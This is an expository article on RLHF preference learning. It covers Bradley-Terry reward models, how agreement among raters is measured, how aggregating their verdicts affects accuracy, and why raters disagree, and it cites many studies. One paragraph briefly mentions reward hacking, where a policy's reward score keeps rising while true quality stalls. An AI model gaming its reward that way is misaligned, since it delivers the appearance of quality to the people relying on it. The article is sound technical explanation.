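# Do more human raters improve preference learning? Rater disagreement and what aggregation does with it

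## How human comparisons train a model, and what "more raters" can mean

Preference learning trains an AI system on judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers use it for qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to write down as a rule, such as whether an explanation is clear or a tone is kind. For language models, the usual form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each comparison, a person called a rater reads a prompt with two answers and says which answer is better. A reward model then learns to predict these judgements by giving each answer a score, and the language model being trained, called the policy, learns to write answers that score highly.

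Raters often disagree, and hiring more of them is an obvious response. Whether this improves the trained system depends on what the extra raters do and what counts as an improvement.

### From the rater's screen to the policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, follows one comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. The rater compared two answers to a question about who the South African president is. Answer A names Cyril Ramaphosa, warns that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. Answer B reads "Jacob Zuma". The rater preferred A.

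Projects ask raters for different kinds of judgments. PRISM raters score each answer from 1 to 100. Raters for the Community Alignment dataset choose only the best of four answers, so the order of the other three is unknown, as *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, by Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025), raters compared two answers using six grades, from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other. They could also reject both, and were asked for a short written reason. Most of this detail disappears before training. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that almost everyone reduces the judgment to one chosen and one rejected answer.

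To build the reward model, developers commonly take a language model, remove its output layer and put in its place a layer that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, links these scores to verdicts:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any score difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.3. The difference is 1.2, and σ(1.2) = 1/(1 + e^−1.2) ≈ 0.77, so the model predicts that 77% of verdicts will favour the Ramaphosa answer. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

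Training adjusts the scores to make the observed verdicts more probable. For each comparison with a chosen answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,w) - r(x,l)\big)$$

If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.26, and training widens the gap a little. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.46, and training narrows the gap by a larger amount. When many raters judge the same comparison and every verdict enters the loss, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of raters who prefer A.

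A large number of comparisons can rest on few independent judgements, because one rater can generate many comparisons. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had raters rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. Nine answers yield 36 pairs, all from one person's ranking. The pairs were so strongly correlated that the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them into the training data as separate data points.

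In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of the high scorers. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

KL measures how much the two policies' probabilities differ, and τ sets how strongly the objective penalises that difference. As Liu and colleagues show, the best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e to the power r/τ. For the South African question, the odds of A over B rise by a factor of 3.3 when τ is 1 and by about 163,000 when τ is 0.1. So when τ is small, the policy can almost always give an answer that 77% of raters prefer. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the policy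 on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption.

These formulas have no term that identifies the rater. The standard model treats all raters as sharing one preference mechanism, so a careless click and a considered minority opinion enter the loss in the same way.

### Three changes under one name

"More raters" can mean repeated labelling, in which several people judge the same comparison. For example, five raters instead of one would read the question about South Africa. MultiPref, a public dataset, has four verdicts per comparison, but training data often have only one. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor judge most comparisons because of cost. *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of how to learn the strength of a preference, randomly drew one of MultiPref's four verdicts for each comparison to imitate typical practice.

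The same money can instead pay for more people who each judge different comparisons. A budget of 40,000 verdicts covers 40,000 comparisons once or 8,000 comparisons five times. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic chose breadth, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would give about the same return on investment as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. But the size of the pool is a poor guide to how many people shaped the model, because roughly 20 prolific crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data. Where breadth does help, the gain may come entirely from the additional prompts, not the additional people.

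A developer can also bring in different kinds of raters, with or without increasing their number. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for each language. MultiPref combines two crowdworkers with two people who hold graduate degrees in the relevant field. The new rater may also be an AI model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for choosing which answers to compare, used a large language model in place of human raters so that its experiments could be large and repeatable. Wang and colleagues object to using GPT-4 as a rater because its accuracy limits the quality of the data and because it favours its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. A stronger model would raise the limit on accuracy but might still favour its own style.

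Real projects combine these changes. Wang and colleagues collected three to five verdicts on each comparison, drew on more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, and used the specialist pools. Their reward models scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test of whether a reward model ranks answers correctly, and beat earlier reward models by about ten percentage points. The result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from repetition, breadth or expertise, and the prompts and answers were different too.

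### What counts as an improvement

The simplest way to test a preference model is against the majority label, the verdict that most raters gave on a comparison. *ResponseRank* trained on single verdicts and tested against majority labels. A stricter test uses verdicts from raters whose judgements played no part in training. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The model's accuracy was 69.6% on the new raters and 72.4% on the raters it had learned from, while raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

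The highest accuracy a model can reach depends on whether it is scored against majority labels or individual raters' verdicts. If 77% of raters prefer the Ramaphosa answer, a model that always picks it agrees with the majority label every time, but with new raters only 77% of the time. A team that replaces the single verdicts in its test set with majority labels can therefore report higher accuracy without changing its model.

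Expert judgement can contradict both, for instance when most raters don't know that Zuma has left office. Calibration is a separate measure of whether 77% of raters prefer an answer when the model puts the probability at 0.77. Finally, one can evaluate the policy directly instead of the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters the finished models' answers, and the raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time.

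The same change can improve one of these measures and worsen another. If five raters vote independently on the South African question, each with a 77% chance of choosing A, the majority chooses A about 92% of the time. Majority labels therefore favor the less popular answer less often, which helps a reward model trained on them rank the pair, but the model learns a probability of 0.92 when the share of raters who prefer A is 0.77. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) proves a general version of this result for a simplified setting in which all raters apply the same linear rule with independent noise. With m raters per item and majority labels, the variance of the learned ranking direction falls roughly as 1/√m, while the scores are too large by a factor of about √m. Keeping every vote leaves the scores at the right size, and the variance falls faster, as 1/m.

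That advantage depends on having the right model of how raters choose. When the model is wrong, the variance under separate votes stops falling as raters are added, while adding raters still helps with majority labels, though slowly. So majority labels are a reasonable choice if one only needs a ranking.

Calibration can also matter more than the choice of raters. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) combined the verdicts of AI judges and scored the resulting probabilities by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. On RewardBench, another test built from ranked answers, reaching a loss of 0.01 took 75 labelled calibration examples with all the judges and more than 300 with only the five best. But calibration, which rescales the probabilities, accounted for most of the reduction in loss. Across methods of combining the judges, the loss ranged from 0.20 to 1.88 before calibration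 and from about 0.005 to 0.023 after it.

A more accurate reward model does not always train a better policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model against several reward models. One ranked every pair correctly but gave the policy's likely answers nearly equal scores. Others ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly but spread the scores further apart. Over the length of the experiment, the perfect ranker improved the policy more slowly than these did. Scores of 0.31 and 0.30 rank two answers in the same order as scores of 1.5 and 0.3, but on a common scale the smaller difference changes the policy very little. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) had earlier reported that moderately accurate reward models produced the best language models.

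Accuracy still matters. Razin and colleagues simulated human preferences with another reward model and trained for only a few passes over the data. They note that in longer runs an inaccurate reward model tends to lead to reward hacking, where the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. A more accurate reward model is still an intermediate result, so anyone buying extra verdicts also needs to test the policy trained with it.

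### What the raters are for

Choosing a measure also means deciding why a rater's judgment should count. In the philosophical paper *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that developers often conflate.

In the role he calls extension, raters stand in for the designers on cases the designers have no time to judge. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, said they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they selected raters by agreement with their own labels. Here an extra vote helps if it catches a mistake, but a wider range of opinion doesn't help, because a rater who sincerely disagrees with the designers is wrong about what they want. A few well-briefed raters may do better than a crowd, and the natural way to evaluate them is to compare their labels with the designers' own.

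Raters may instead supply evidence, and the effect of adding more then depends on what the evidence is about. On a factual question, such as who holds an office, more raters should help if each is right more often than not and their errors are independent, which are the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem. Expertise also helps, as does diversity where people in a particular position can see a harm that others miss. If the question is what a community finds offensive, raters are more like poll respondents, and adding more gives a more precise estimate of the share who hold a given view. With a true share of 77%, ten randomly drawn raters leave a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and a hundred leave about 4. Coyne argues that a developer should give the reward model this share instead of a yes or no, and should not treat agreement between raters as a sign of quality.

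The third role is authority. Raters have a say because they represent the people the system affects, as a legislature does, and their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer thinks it mistaken. A single rater lacks this authority. According to Coyne, a group gains it by being a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer must also accept being bound by the result. More raters help to the extent that they make the group more representative. Adding fifty more from the same unrepresentative pool does not make the group more legitimate, even if it makes the reward model more accurate. Filtering raters for agreement with the designers defeats the purpose of having them represent the population.

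The roles are normative, so they cannot be used to predict whether a given dataset will improve a model, but they show why a single rule for all raters is hard to defend. In the South African comparison, naming the right president is a matter of evidence, while the amount of hedging is a matter of style, which Coyne would mostly leave to the designers. A single click on answer A combines both judgments. He recommends asking about such qualities separately, and choosing raters, instructing them and combining their judgments differently for each quality. This requires more computation and leaves open how much weight each quality should have in the final reward.

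## How often raters disagree about which answer is better

Two people who compare the same pair of AI-written answers usually pick the same one between 60% and 80% of the time. If they chose at random, they would agree 50% of the time. The rate depends on the task, the people, how researchers treat ties, and which judgments they discard before counting, so two projects can publish quite different figures even if their raters agreed about equally. Agreement limits how accurately a reward model can predict a single judgment, so it matters when deciding how many raters to hire.

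### Measuring agreement

Pairwise agreement is the chance that two raters drawn at random give the same verdict on the same comparison. With more than two raters, it is the share of rater pairs that agree. Four raters form six pairs. If three raters prefer answer A and one prefers B, only the three pairs within the majority agree, so pairwise agreement is 50%, even though a three-to-one vote looks fairly decisive.

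On a two-way choice, raters often match by luck. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 comparisons:

| | Rater 2 prefers A | Rater 2 prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 prefers A | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| Rater 1 prefers B | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 72. But each picks A half the time, so two raters who never read the answers would still match on about 50. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement, p_e, from the observed agreement, p_o, and divides by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

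$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.72 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.44$$

The raters would also agree on 72 of 100 comparisons if they shared a firm view on 44 and tossed coins on the other 56, matching by luck on 28. This is why 72% agreement gives only a modest kappa.

Kappa also depends on how often raters use each verdict. If both raters chose the first answer 70% of the time, they would agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time by chance, and the same 72% agreement would give a kappa of 0.33.

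When raters use grades, a near miss should cost less than a flat contradiction. Quadratic-weighted kappa multiplies each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two grades:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here O is the observed share of items that received grade i from one rater and j from the other, and E is the share expected by chance. On a scale from 0 to 4, a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. With only two verdicts, the weighted and plain versions are equal.

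Kappa can be low even when raters are careful. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had people score answers from 0 to 4 on several qualities. Even after heavy filtering, weighted kappa was 0.43 for coherence, compared with 0.79 for helpfulness. Nearly all the answers were coherent, with an average score of 3.64, so raters had little real variation to agree about.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing verdicts. It compares the average disagreement between verdicts on the same item, D_o, with the average disagreement between verdicts drawn from the whole pool, D_e:

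$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

In the example, D_o is 0.28. The pool has 100 verdicts for A and 100 for B, so D_e is 0.5025 and alpha is 0.443, almost the same as kappa. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, used alpha when they pooled four verdicts per comparison, because Cohen's kappa works for only two raters. Wang and colleagues kept weighted kappa for HelpSteer2, reasoning that their roughly 1,000 raters seldom judged the same items, but alpha also allows for missing ratings.

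### What projects have measured

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes training models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts, and reports that paid raters agreed with one another on 72% of the training comparisons they shared. The researchers agreed with one another only slightly more often, at 73% with a standard error of 4 points. They agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy, and about 80% when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. When they had discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion can evidently resolve many disagreements, but the figure doesn't show how often it corrected a mistake and how often one researcher gave way.

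Ouyang and colleagues found similar rates in 2022 on a much wider range of instructions. The raters who produced their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second, unscreened group did so 77.3% of the time.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time. The comparable figure from Stiennon and colleagues is 77%, on a subset of their comparisons. Open-ended chat may be harder to judge than summaries, but the two teams also managed their raters differently. Stiennon and colleagues gave raters detailed instructions and regular feedback to help them match the researchers' judgments, while Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their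 sample of about 320 comparisons was unrepresentative, since their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

Two public datasets allow a closer look because they include several verdicts on every comparison. MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons on 5,323 prompts. *ResponseRank* reports that it had 227 raters, which is about 184 verdicts per rater. Raters could call a tie, and they marked each preference as slight or clear. HelpSteer2 contains 10,681 pairs of answers, almost all to prompts that ChatGPT users had shared. Three raters scored each answer, and two more scored it if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness, so each answer had 3.41 raters on average.

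In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released the individual raters' judgements behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including the HelpSteer2 pairs that the original release had left out because raters disagreed. For HelpSteer2, they calculated each rater's preference by subtracting one answer's helpfulness score from the other's. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. They counted a comparison as diverging if raters favoured opposite answers and at least one preference was more than slight, which was true of 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

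MultiPref has more disagreement than HelpSteer2 under the looser rule, but less when we count only comparisons where each answer had at least one rater clearly in favour (11% against 15%). The 39% also can't be compared directly with the 28% of rater pairs who disagreed about Reddit summaries, because each additional rater adds another chance of disagreement. If 83% of raters favoured the more popular answer on every comparison, two raters would disagree 28% of the time, while a group of four would have some disagreement 52% of the time.

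Other projects have measured agreement on narrower questions. While comparing and training chat models, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) asked which of two answers was better overall, and *Safe RLHF* (2023) asked about helpfulness and safety separately. *RMB* (2024), a test for reward models, also separated helpfulness from harmlessness. *HREF* (2024) covered eleven kinds of instruction. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) asked raters to compare the HelpSteer2 answers directly.

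| Source | Year | What raters judged | Who judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | Paid raters with each other | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Summaries, subset | Paid raters with researchers | 77% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Answers to instructions | Training raters; unscreened raters | 72.6%; 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | Chat replies | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |
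| *How Far Can Camels Go?* | 2023 | Answers to instructions | Two raters per comparison | 72%, with half credit for some ties |
| *Safe RLHF* | 2023 | Helpfulness; safety; both in one question | Crowdworkers | 69.0%; 66.5%; 61.7% |
| *RMB* | 2024 | Helpfulness; harmlessness | University students | 70%; 86% |
| *HREF* | 2024 | Answers to instructions | Four graduates per comparison | 67.0%, each rater against the others |
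| Wang and colleagues | 2024 | HelpSteer2 answers, compared directly | Mostly three to five raters | weighted kappa 0.489 raw, 0.878 filtered |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | MultiPref | Four raters | weighted kappa 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | HelpSteer2, from separate scores | Three to five raters | weighted kappa 0.389 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 2025 | Chat replies from Anthropic's 2022 data | Two students per comparison | 59%, with ties as a third verdict |
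| Wang and colleagues | 2025 | HelpSteer3-Preference | Three to five raters, including specialists | weighted kappa 0.890, filtered |

### Why the rates differ

Ties alone can move the result by more than 20 points. Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 computer science students judge 720 comparisons, two students to each, with the option of no preference. The students used that option for 20% of their verdicts. Dsouza and Kovatchev published a strict rate of 59% and a lenient rate of 81%, and from these figures one can work out what the rules of other projects would have given on the same verdicts:

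| Treatment of ties | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A tie is a third verdict, and the two raters must match | 59% |
| Raters must choose, and those who see no difference toss a coin | about 66% |
| One tie earns half a point | 70% |
| Drop every comparison on which either rater called a tie | about 72% |
| A tie agrees with anything | 81% |

*How Far Can Camels Go?* used the half-point rule. Stiennon and colleagues dropped indifferent verdicts when they compared raters with researchers. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues offered no tie option so that raters would look harder for small differences. Because studies treat ties differently, the students' 59% and the 72% from 2020 may reflect much the same level of agreement.

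Filtering can change the figure even more. On HelpSteer2-Preference, raters used the same six grades as on HelpSteer3-Preference, numbered from −3 to 3 without a zero. Weighted kappa on the raw verdicts was 0.489. Wang and colleagues then kept the three closest verdicts on each comparison and dropped the comparison if those three spanned more than two points. For example, they would drop a comparison with verdicts of −3, −1, 2 and 3 because the three closest, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. This filter removed 10% of comparisons and raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping comparisons whose average verdict rounded to zero, 22% of the samples, raised it to 0.878.

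Keeping the closest three verdicts makes raters appear to agree even when they don't. If five people each toss a coin, at least three coins always land on the same side, so on a two-way choice this rule would turn pure chance into perfect agreement. The kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference was calculated after the same kind of filtering. It measures agreement among the remaining verdicts, so it is not evidence that the dataset's raters agreed more than those of MultiPref. Wang and colleagues remove comparisons with wide disagreement because the task may be too subjective or raters may have missed something. The filter therefore removes real differences of opinion along with label noise, and the filtered data don't show how much of each there was.

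Some of the improvement in such projects comes from changes other than discarding verdicts. While collecting HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues clarified how raters should treat unclear prompts and earlier turns of a conversation, and their vendor added human reviews. The researchers also began keeping only the three closest scores and removing raters who often disagreed with others, and about half of all scores never reached the final dataset. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 over this period. The clearer instructions probably contributed to this increase, but we don't know how much.

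Selecting raters carefully does not clearly make them agree more. *HREF* recruited native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree and an approval rating above 99% on earlier work, but agreement was only 67%. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, the unscreened group agreed more than the raters who had passed a screening test. The test measured sensitivity to harmful content and to the preferences of different groups, which need not make people agree on everyday requests. The specialists who judged science and code for HelpSteer3-Preference had kappas of 0.894 and 0.897, compared with 0.896 for the general pool, although filtering may have hidden a difference.

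How hard the two answers are to compare has a clearer effect. When the same small group of researchers judged Reddit summaries, their agreement ranged from 65% to 80% depending on the kind of pair. In *HREF*, agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across task types. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute much of this variation to the gap in quality between the two answers, since almost everyone notices when one is plainly worse. As models improve, both answers are more often good, so agreement may fall. All the rates above are for answers from models of 2024 or earlier, and raters may well agree less about the output of current models.

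Which items raters disagree on depends partly on how they are asked to judge them. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same students compare answers and, at another time, score them one by one. Overall agreement was similar, but the students disagreed on largely different items, with a correlation of only 0.2 between the two patterns of disagreement.

Agreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge. Crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they gave a single verdict on both. This supports Coyne's advice to ask about different qualities separately, since two raters may see the same strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently. The students in *RMB*, who had a list of features to consider for each prompt, agreed more on harmlessness (86%) than on helpfulness (70%), so the two studies don't establish which quality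 is easier to judge.

### How accurate a reward model can be

Rater disagreement limits how accurately a reward model can predict single verdicts, however much data it has. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) describe each comparison by the fraction of the rater population that prefers one answer to the other. They note that when preferences are diverse enough, every possible reward function will often disagree with raters. The rate at which pairs of raters agree gives a rough estimate of how often this happens.

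Let q be the share of raters who prefer the more popular answer, so that q lies between 0.5 and 1. As on the South African question, the best a model can do without knowing the rater is to pick the popular answer, which is right with probability q. Two random raters agree if both prefer the popular answer or both prefer the other, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². It helps to write both in terms of the popular answer's lead, d = 2q − 1:

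$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1 + d^2}{2}, \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \frac{1 + d}{2}$$

Now average over all comparisons and call the average agreement a. The first formula fixes the average of d² at 2a − 1. The best accuracy depends on the average of d, which agreement does not fix but does confine. Because d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so the average of d is at least 2a − 1. And because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, the average of d is at most √(2a − 1). Therefore

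$$a \;\le\; \text{best accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

When raters agree 72% of the time, 2a − 1 is 0.44, which is the kappa from the worked example. The ceiling is then between 72% and about 83%. At 65% agreement it is between 65% and 77%, and at 80% agreement it is between 80% and 89%.

The low end applies when every comparison is either unanimous or evenly split. Gooding and Mansoor give an example of each from the Reddit data. Two summaries of a post about whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip split 22 raters 11 to 11. For a post about dating a married man, all 22 chose the same summary. If 44% of comparisons were unanimous and 56% were evenly split, raters would agree 72% of the time. A model could also score 72%, by getting all of the unanimous comparisons right but only half of the split ones.

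The high end applies when raters split about 83 to 17 on every comparison. Two raters again agree 72% of the time, but a model that always picks the majority's favourite matches a rater's choice 83% of the time. It predicts a rater better than another rater does because it never takes the minority side. This ceiling is the same whether the 17% misread the answers or sincerely preferred the less popular one, but whether the model ought to ignore them depends heavily on which of these happened.

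Real data will fall somewhere between these two extremes. If, for example, the popular answer's share were spread evenly from 50% to 100%, agreement would be 67% and the ceiling 75%. Locating real data within the range takes more than two verdicts per comparison. A third verdict doesn't help, because the chance that three raters are unanimous also depends only on the average of d². A fourth helps only a little. With 72% pairwise agreement, four raters would be unanimous on 51% of comparisons in the low-end pattern and 48% in the high-end pattern. A thousand comparisons would barely distinguish the two patterns, but ten thousand should be enough.

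When Stiennon and colleagues replaced one rater's verdict on the Reddit summaries with the majority of three, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If researchers voted like the raters, agreement would have stayed at 72% under the low-end pattern and risen to 78% under the high-end pattern. This indirectly suggests a ceiling nearer 83% than 72%, but raters and researchers overlapped on only part of the data, and the researchers were not a random draw from the same pool.

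A reward model that matches the agreement between raters may still be well below the ceiling, though such models are commonly said to have reached human level. On news summaries, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues predicted raters' preferences 66.5% of the time, almost equal to the 66.9% agreement between raters. With that level of agreement, the ceiling could be as high as 79%, which would leave the model about 13 points short. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues also predicted familiar raters' preferences nearly as often as those raters agreed with each other. They may have already been at the ceiling, or as much as 11 points below it.

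A reward model that gives each answer one score may be unable to close some of that gap. Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of single scores can reproduce that cycle. A model can, however, exceed the ceiling if its input identifies the rater, or if the test set contains only majority labels or only comparisons filtered for agreement. For example, a model can reach 90% accuracy on a filtered test set even if raters agree only 72% of the time on unfiltered comparisons.

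## Why raters disagree

When three raters choose one answer and a fourth chooses the other, the fourth may have clicked carelessly, changed her mind since the day before, understood the question differently, or had different tastes. The votes look the same in each case, but adding another rater helps much more in some cases than in others.

### Four causes

A comparison that Zhang and colleagues take from MultiPref can illustrate all four. The prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words. The other essentially says, in 53 words, that it depends on personal preference.

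Suppose everyone prefers the short answer, but each rater clicks the wrong one 10% of the time through haste or inattention. These slips are mostly independent, so adding raters helps. A majority of three would be wrong less than 3% of the time. But extra raters mostly repeat an error that many people make for the same reason, such as believing a false claim because it sounds right.

A rater can also pay full attention and still choose the short answer today and the long one tomorrow. If she would choose the short answer three times out of four, she has a weak preference, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent. More verdicts then help estimate how common such preferences are. If nobody has any preference, more verdicts only confirm that raters choose each answer equally often. If the wording of the question or the order of the answers biases everyone in the same direction, adding raters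 doesn't remove the bias. Slips and this kind of instability together make up label noise, meaning verdicts that differ from what the same rater would say on careful reflection.

Two attentive and consistent raters may still disagree because they interpret "better" differently. One takes it to mean more informative, and the other takes it to mean quicker to use. Rewriting the instructions would help more than adding another rater, who would add a vote for one interpretation without settling which one the developer meant.

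Some people reliably choose short answers. If others reliably choose long ones, the result is a split comparison, in which raters have opposed but stable preferences and no verdict is an error. Adding raters gives a more precise estimate of the share of people who prefer each kind of answer, but it can't reveal a single correct verdict because there isn't one.

### Looking for causes in the texts

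Zhang and colleagues tried to sort real disagreements by cause. They read 100 randomly chosen diverging comparisons from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and developed a list of ten causes. One comparison can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one model describes itself and another shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
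| Verbosity | 356 or 53 words about necklaces | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot, in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Attempting a garbled sum or calling it impossible | 4% | 4% |
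| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in an answer | The wrong algorithm for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

The mix of reasons depends on the prompts. Raters often disagreed about refusals in MultiPref and hardly ever in HelpSteer2, probably because MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's collection of harmful requests.

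Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements result from "individual predilections rather than annotator errors", and that factors such as verbosity, complexity or underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of them. Their examples make this plausible, since nobody could say which Jabberwocky recipe is correct. But the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the raters to judge again, so they could not distinguish a rater who firmly prefers brevity from one who picked the short answer on a whim.

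Two answers to an open question nearly always differ in length or layout, so a reader looking for the cause of a disagreement will usually find a stylistic one, even if the real cause was a careless click. Zhang and colleagues coded only comparisons on which raters disagreed. Coding unanimous comparisons the same way would show whether large differences in length are more common where raters disagree.

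The list also has no category for raters' own mistakes. Its last category covers mistakes in the answers, which some raters may have missed and others may have noticed but forgiven. So the 14% and 24% are not rates of rater error, and some of the remaining comparisons contain rater error.

Slips alone could produce a lot of disagreement. MultiPref had four raters per comparison, so a single slip can make a comparison count as diverging. If all four clearly preferred the same answer and each clicked the wrong one 12% of the time, about 40% of comparisons would show a disagreement, close to the 39% that Zhang and colleagues found. Such slips would split the raters two against two on only about 7% of comparisons, so checking the individual verdicts for even splits could help test this explanation. The 39% figure leaves out comparisons with only ties or slight preferences, where many verdicts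 would probably be near-random.

The coding was moderately reliable. Three of the researchers labelled 50 new comparisons from each dataset. Kappa, which required the whole set of causes to match, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62 respectively. Another coder might therefore have produced noticeably different percentages. Sampling adds more uncertainty. With 100 comparisons, a frequency of 38% has a standard error of about five points, so the gap between 38% and 44% for verbosity may be due to chance.

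The existing data would allow a partial check on whether these tastes are stable. If some MultiPref raters have a lasting taste for brevity, those who favour short answers in one half of their comparisons should also favour them in the other half. Finding this pattern would show that stable tastes exist, but not how much of the remaining disagreement is noise.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

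Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who were asked the same political questions at different times often gave only weakly related answers. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the judgements used in RLHF have the same problem. They looked for it in two datasets where the same person had rated similar items more than once.

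Ghafouri and colleagues used a measure of similarity in meaning to find 683 pairs of closely similar items in PRISM, with both items in each pair scored by the same rater. In 136 of the pairs, or 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. But only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater may have liked one answer more than the other. In a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues counted 43,933 pairs, and the rate was 55%. PRISM therefore gives no firm estimate of how often raters contradict themselves.

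The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. It includes 100 raters and only seven pairs of prompts. A rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases, or 36%. But 392 of those 673 cases come from four pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues expected to receive different scores, such as a prompt about winning the trust of children under 12 online and its partner about teenagers. On the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points and 29% by more than 15. The 29% is a better estimate than the 36% of how often a change of wording shifts a rater's score by that much.

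Whether more raters would cure this depends on whether they move together. Two of the equivalent pairs differ sharply in this respect:

| What both prompts ask for | Raters who moved by more than 30 points | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

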